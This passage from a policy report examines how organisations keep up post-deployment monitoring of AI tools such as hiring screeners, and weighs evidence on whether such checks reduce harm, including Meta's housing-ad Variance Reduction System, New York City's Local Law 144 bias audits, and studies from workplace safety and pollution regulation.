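**Operating money** may also affect whether the checks continue. The hospital surveys support this indirectly, since richer hospitals check more, although they also differ in other ways. An employer can work out how much staff time the checks will take before it buys a tool. Each month, the count might take two hours, reading 60 rejections six, and reading 25 planted cases two and a half. Three recruiters who each screen 20 applications by hand would need six hours in total, and a quarterly drill for four people averages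 just over five hours a month. Together, the checks take about 22 hours a month. Screening every application by hand would take 50, so a tool that promised to save 50 hours would save about 28. Managers who see that figure before launch can decide whether the tool is still worth having, but if they first see it afterwards, they are likely to cut the checks.

**A named owner.** At Veterans Affairs, two offices with no formal relationship shared responsibility for AI in health care, and the patient safety staff belonged to neither. This shows what can happen without an owner, but not that naming one would have prevented it. M-25-21 requires an agency to notify the White House budget office within 30 days if its chief AI officer changes or the post falls vacant. The employer could require the same notice to a senior manager when the tool's owner leaves.

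**Approvals can be given an expiry date**, so that if everyone forgets about the process, the tool stops instead of running on without checks. The federal deadline is the best test of this so far, and the results were mixed. Some systems were withdrawn, some were relabelled, and five departments were silent. A company that depends on a tool may also renew its approval without a review. Renewal should therefore require the year's records, and a manager who finds four monthly counts missing should have to explain in writing why the tool should run for another year. The employer should also ban changes to the tool's classification in the month before renewal.

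M-25-21 encourages agencies to seek contracts that provide for continued monitoring and that stop vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. An agency that can't examine a model directly must test it by sending queries and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting results back. The second method relies on the vendor's honesty, and the memorandum advises agencies to make sure that vendors haven't trained their models on the test data. A federal department can insist on these contract terms more easily than an employer with 500 applicants a month can. Small customers could ask for them together through a trade association.

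A drill tests whether the arrangements still work, including those that depend on people who have since left. If the employer ran a drill every quarter, it would learn within three months that a contact had left. In the Medicare case, a single test message would have revealed the delay at the agency's inbox. Neither example shows that drills reduce harm from AI.

**Reporting to the board.** At Veterans Affairs, the patient safety centre and the inspector general raised much the same problem. The centre asked colleagues, without result, while the inspector general wrote to the head of the health service, published the warning and got a response. An employer's analyst has no power to publish such a warning, but can have a fixed place on the directors' agenda. The report should be drawn from the records, not from a manager's summary of them, and an internal auditor should check a few of the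 figures.

A head of recruitment with clear written authority to suspend an AI screening tool will still hesitate if that means finding 50 hours of screening time at a day's notice. The employer should agree in advance which recruiters would take over the screening and what other work they would drop.

All seven remedies are themselves processes, so they can lapse too. They also add to the paperwork that participants in the NIST workshops said was already discouraging monitoring. A small employer that can manage only one remedy at first should start with the expiry date, because the renewal form can cover most of the others, with space for the owner's name, next year's hours, the twelve ratios, the date of the last drill and the provider's update notices. The finance department already tracks when contracts run out, so it could track this date too.

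## Is there evidence that ongoing processes reduce harm?

The employer in the example would spend about 22 hours a month on its checks, and it has good reason to ask whether they make decisions fairer for applicants. Good evidence would come from studies that measure what happens to the people affected, such as how many suitable applicants a tool wrongly rejects, and that compare organisations that run the process with similar ones that don't. Records of completed counts and drills can't show whether decisions have become fairer.

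A provider of AI hiring tools could test whether monitoring reduces bias by turning on monthly bias counts for a randomly chosen half of its customers. A year later, outside recruiters would reread a sample of rejections from every customer. No such trial of AI monitoring appears to exist. If 10% of employers develop a serious bias fault in a year without monitoring, and monitoring halves that rate, the trial would need about 430 employers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

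Simply comparing companies that monitor with companies that don't is much less reliable, because companies that monitor are probably more careful in other ways too. Monitoring also changes how many incidents a company records, so recorded incidents can rise even when the number of faults falls. For example, a company might have 40 faults a year and notice 4 of them before it starts monitoring, then have 20 and notice 16 afterward.

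### Meta's housing advertisements

The best evidence on an AI system comes from a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms choose who in that audience sees the advertisement. In June 2022 the US government alleged that for housing advertisements these algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta settled within days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to build a new system to reduce the disparities.

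Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Each time Meta could show someone an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction between the advertisers who want to reach that person. VRS periodically measures who has seen a housing advertisement so far, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to the one that was eligible to see it. The measure is

gap = ½ × sum over groups of |*e* − *d*|

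Here *e* is a group's share of all the advertisements that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days, and *d* is its share of the showings of this advertisement. If *e* is 50% and *d* is 40% for women, the gap is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Users state their own sex, but Meta doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode.

Meta and the Justice Department set targets, rising in stages, for the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a gap of 10% and the share that had to stay within 5%. Every four months, Meta reported its results to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. The table gives the figures for advertisements shown at least 300 times, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024).

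| Share of advertisements with | Target, January to April 2023 | Result | Target, May to August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap by sex of 10% or less | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| A gap by sex of 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| A gap by estimated race of 10% or less | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| A gap by estimated race of 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

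Meta met every target, and the results improved as the targets rose. But the table has no figures from before VRS, so it can't show how much the system changed. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and they matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying data. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data. In the 2023 test, the random noise Meta adds to protect users' privacy worsened the results rather than inflating them, cutting the share of advertisements within 5% from 54.2% to 32.9%.

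Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, made the missing comparison without Meta's help. They bought identical advertisements in pairs, declaring one as a housing advertisement, which switches VRS on, and leaving the other undeclared. They advertised products other than housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the gap was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. The gap by sex was already under 5% in most pairs, so VRS had little to correct.

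Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements with VRS. This estimate makes those advertisements look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been. The raw audiences still show a large change. In all three tests, an advertisement for a hair product went to an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without VRS and about 43% to 44% Black with it.

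### What Meta's targets left out

In the same tests, an advertisement with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Meta did not absorb this increase, so advertisers paid it.

Imana and colleagues also found three weaknesses in the settlement's terms. One is that the targets count how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. If Meta showed an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each count for half of the total.

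The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, whether 1,000 people see it or a million. Meta could have met the 81% target for race among advertisements with more than 1,000 showings while ignoring the 19% shown most often. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the 19% shown most often accounted for 79% of all showings. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's published results would not have revealed it. The paired tests can't show whether Meta did this either, since each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20.

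Finally, a company can close a gap by giving the better-treated group less, which researchers call levelling down. The employer could do this without meaning to if its provider responded to the ratio of 0.70 by making the tool stricter with group A, so that it selected 56 people from that group instead of 80. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 14% and the ratio would return to 1.0, but the tool would not select any more people from group B.

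Nobody measured whether VRS helped anyone find a home. Seeing an advertisement is only an early step towards renting a flat, so a more evenly distributed audience may not make the housing market more equal. The evidence on VRS is still unusually good for an AI process, because outsiders could measure the effect by comparing the system's output with and without the process.

The court's oversight under Meta's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice ran until 27 June 2026. Measurements from after that date would help show whether a company keeps up a process once it no longer has to prove that it does. There appear to be no public ones, but anyone could make them. Repeating all 36 of the pairs that Imana and colleagues ran, for race and sex together, would cost about $1,440 in advertising.

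### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios, which the city calls impact ratios, by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The law doesn't cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

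*Null Compliance*, a study by researchers who included a team at Cornell University, looked for published audits at 391 employers and found 18, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That is under 5%, but the remaining employers were not necessarily all breaking the law.

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. If the employer in the example told its recruiters to give the tool's result the same weight as work history, it could conclude it needed no audit.

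Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that uses no such tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered. The compliance rate would be about 5% if all 391 employers had tools that the law covers, but 50% if only 36 did. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. The published audits are also a poor sample, because employers have discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 has more reason to look for a legal basis for not posting it than one with a ratio of 0.98.

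### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

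The Comptroller's staff also phoned the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Real complaints were very rare. Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and the employers least likely to comply are also unlikely to have disclosed that they use one.

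Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for each further violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of noncompliance could cost an employer more than $500,000. But an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to fear even a fine that large.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, use technical experts and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement, though their firm would benefit from that because it sells advice on bias audits.

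Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. These developments make checks more likely, but only published cases or a new count of audits will show whether employers' behaviour has changed.

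Even if every employer complied, it would be unclear whether the law reduces harm, because nobody has compared how applicants fared before and after it, or in New York and in similar cities. Some employers may have responded by giving up their tools. Whether that helps applicants depends on how fair the recruiters are, as Amsterdam's test of its own caseworkers showed.

### A study of 480 incidents

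*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), a study of public incidents, seems at first to offer much stronger support for monitoring. It started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and excluded older cases, scams, copyright disputes and others that did not fit, leaving 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Software then searched the reports for words suggesting whether the organisation had followed nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and EU privacy law.

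Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence in 77.1% of the 480 incidents of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. The organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 incidents, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had revealed the rest. Of the 24, 87.5% counted as compliant or partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues say internal monitoring plausibly contributes directly to better compliance, and suggest that organisations start with it.

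The comparison is close to circular. To decide whether an organisation had complied with Article 72, the software searched for words about monitoring and checked how the incident was discovered. An incident detected by the organisation's own monitoring therefore counted as evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues then found more monitoring in these incidents than in the others. This method almost guaranteed a large difference, and their statistical test (p < 0.001) can't correct for that.

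The legal ratings are also doubtful. The AI Act only became law in 2024, and its monitoring duty has almost no practical effect yet. Many systems in the database aren't high-risk under the Act or were never used in the EU. Mumtaz and colleagues say they did not aim to replace a legal judgement, but calling these cases "non-compliant" still suggests someone broke a rule. For the NIST framework, they treat the outcomes under Manage 1 as monitoring and those under Manage 4 as taking a system out of use. NIST puts monitoring after deployment under Manage 4 and switching a system off under Manage 2.

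Searching for keywords also introduces errors. A journalist who writes about a biased tool may never ask whether the company was monitoring it, so an article that doesn't mention monitoring doesn't mean there was none. Nobody has yet checked the software's ratings against those of legal experts, which Mumtaz and colleagues recommend as a next step.

They also acknowledge that the database misses incidents that companies find and fix quietly, which could distort the results a great deal. Suppose there are 2,000 faults, and companies find half of them and outsiders find the rest. If 5% of the faults found by companies and 95% of those found by outsiders become public, the database will contain 50 faults found by companies and 950 found by outsiders. Only 5% of its incidents would then come from internal monitoring, the same share as in the study, although companies had found half of the faults.

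The study can't show that monitoring reduces harm, because it covers only incidents and has no incident-free systems for comparison. It also measures evidence of compliance rather than the number or severity of injuries. It does support the more modest claim that outsiders bring most publicly known AI failures to light.

### Older standards for safety and the environment

Organisations have used management systems for workplace safety and pollution for decades, and the standards for these systems follow much the same cycle of planning, checking and correcting as ISO/IEC 42001. Researchers in these fields have counts of harm that many companies must keep, which AI researchers still lack. US employers record injuries, and factories measure or estimate their emissions.

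For workplace safety, the closest comparison is *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). It compared US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of today's ISO standard for workplace safety, with similar uncertified ones. Certification was followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses, a substantial drop in harm to people. But companies that seek a certificate may have already decided to take safety more seriously, and matching can't rule out such differences.

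A management standard that isn't about safety does less to reduce injuries. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with others that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall. Similarly, an AI management system probably won't make hiring fairer unless the employer uses it to measure fairness.

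Environmental studies have found broadly similar results. In two 2005 studies, Potoski and Prakash found that US facilities that had joined ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their emissions more than non-members and complied better with air-pollution law. Both studies adjusted for differences between facilities that chose to join and those that didn't. All the facilities were already subject to inspections and fines, so the studies can't show what the standard would achieve where neither exists.

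Experiments give firmer evidence on outside checks. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the regulator chose at random, the result is unlikely to reflect differences in how careful the companies already were.

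Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe an experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

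More checks don't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that extra random inspections in Gujarat improved factories' compliance only slightly. It argues that inspectors were worse at finding the heaviest polluters when visits were random than when they could choose where to go, and the regulator mostly reserved its penalties for extreme cases.

### How far this carries over to AI

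Employers usually know when someone breaks an arm at work, but the employer in the example doesn't know when its tool has turned down a good applicant unless it interviews some of the people rejected. It therefore has less information to use in the same cycle of checking and correcting.

A new guard on a machine also tends to stay in place, while the next update to an AI tool may undo a correction. The effect of yearly audits on factories may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would work on a tool that changes every month.

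In another respect, pollution is a better comparison than workplace injuries. An injured worker costs the employer money and is on site to complain, while pollution mostly harms people outside the factory. Rejected applicants are also outsiders, and the employer loses little when its tool treats them unfairly. The results from Gujarat are therefore particularly relevant, because an employer usually hires its own bias auditor, a company pays the firm that certifies it to ISO/IEC 42001, and Meta paid Guidehouse. These arrangements don't show that any of the reviewers were dishonest, but they are a reason to have someone else repeat part of the work, as the Comptroller did in New York.

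The older studies make it plausible that a management system for AI could reduce harm, but they can't show by how much. An employer that expected 20% fewer wrongful rejections because certified workplaces had 20% fewer injuries would be guessing.

### Which features accompany better results

The table compares the arrangements by their targets and their checks.

| Arrangement | Target | Who checks | Result |
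|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's housing advertisements | Public and numerical | A reviewer that Meta pays, with the government's consent | Gap by race below 10% in all 18 paired tests |
| Meta's job and credit advertisements | None published | No required outside reviewer | Gap by race still above 10% in tests of one advertisement |
| New York City's hiring tools | None | An auditor the employer hires, and a city agency that rarely looked further | Effect on applicants unknown |
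| Certified US workplaces | Each workplace sets its own | A certifier the workplace hires | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Inspected workplaces in California | Legal safety rules | Government inspectors | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Factories in Gujarat | Legal pollution limits | Auditors the regulator assigns, with some repeat measurements | Pollution down by 0.21 standard deviations |

Meta's advertisements offer the best evidence for numerical targets. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes the reviewer's first verification as another step towards fairness. The company later chose to extend VRS to job and credit advertisements, where it had no court-approved targets to meet. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the 60% to 65% without VRS than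 to the 43% to 44% for housing. The company and the system were the same, so the obligation to meet targets for housing is a likely reason for the difference. However, the comparison rests on one advertisement and three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons to set the system differently.

New York's law set no target, so the ratios published under it didn't oblige anyone to act. The employer's monthly count has a consequence that the city's yearly audit lacks, because the employer has a written minimum of 0.8. But a company that has to meet a number tends to improve whatever that number counts, so the numbers chosen for a target matter as much as having one, as the gaps in Meta's targets show.

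Results were better with outside checks in California and in Gujarat's audits, and the random designs make it likely that the checks caused the improvement. Outside checks seem to work best when the checker can gather its own evidence. Imana and colleagues ran test advertisements, which Guidehouse could not do, and found the extra cost and the weaker results for jobs and credit. The employer could ask an internal auditor to recount one month from the original applications instead of reading the analyst's spreadsheet.

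The effect of penalties is harder to isolate because they nearly always come with inspections. New York's experience suggests that large fines achieve little when an employer is unlikely to be caught. Meta's penalty was tiny for a company of its size, but Meta still met its targets, probably because it had to answer to a court and publish the results.

Meta's case is also the only one here with a figure for what an AI process costs the people who use the system. Part of that cost may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues split an advertiser's budget between groups instead of adjusting its bids, and reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. In California, inspections had no detectable effect on jobs. Nobody appears to have compared what employers spent on New York's bias audits with what applicants gained, so a city that wanted to copy the law could not judge whether it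 was worth the money.
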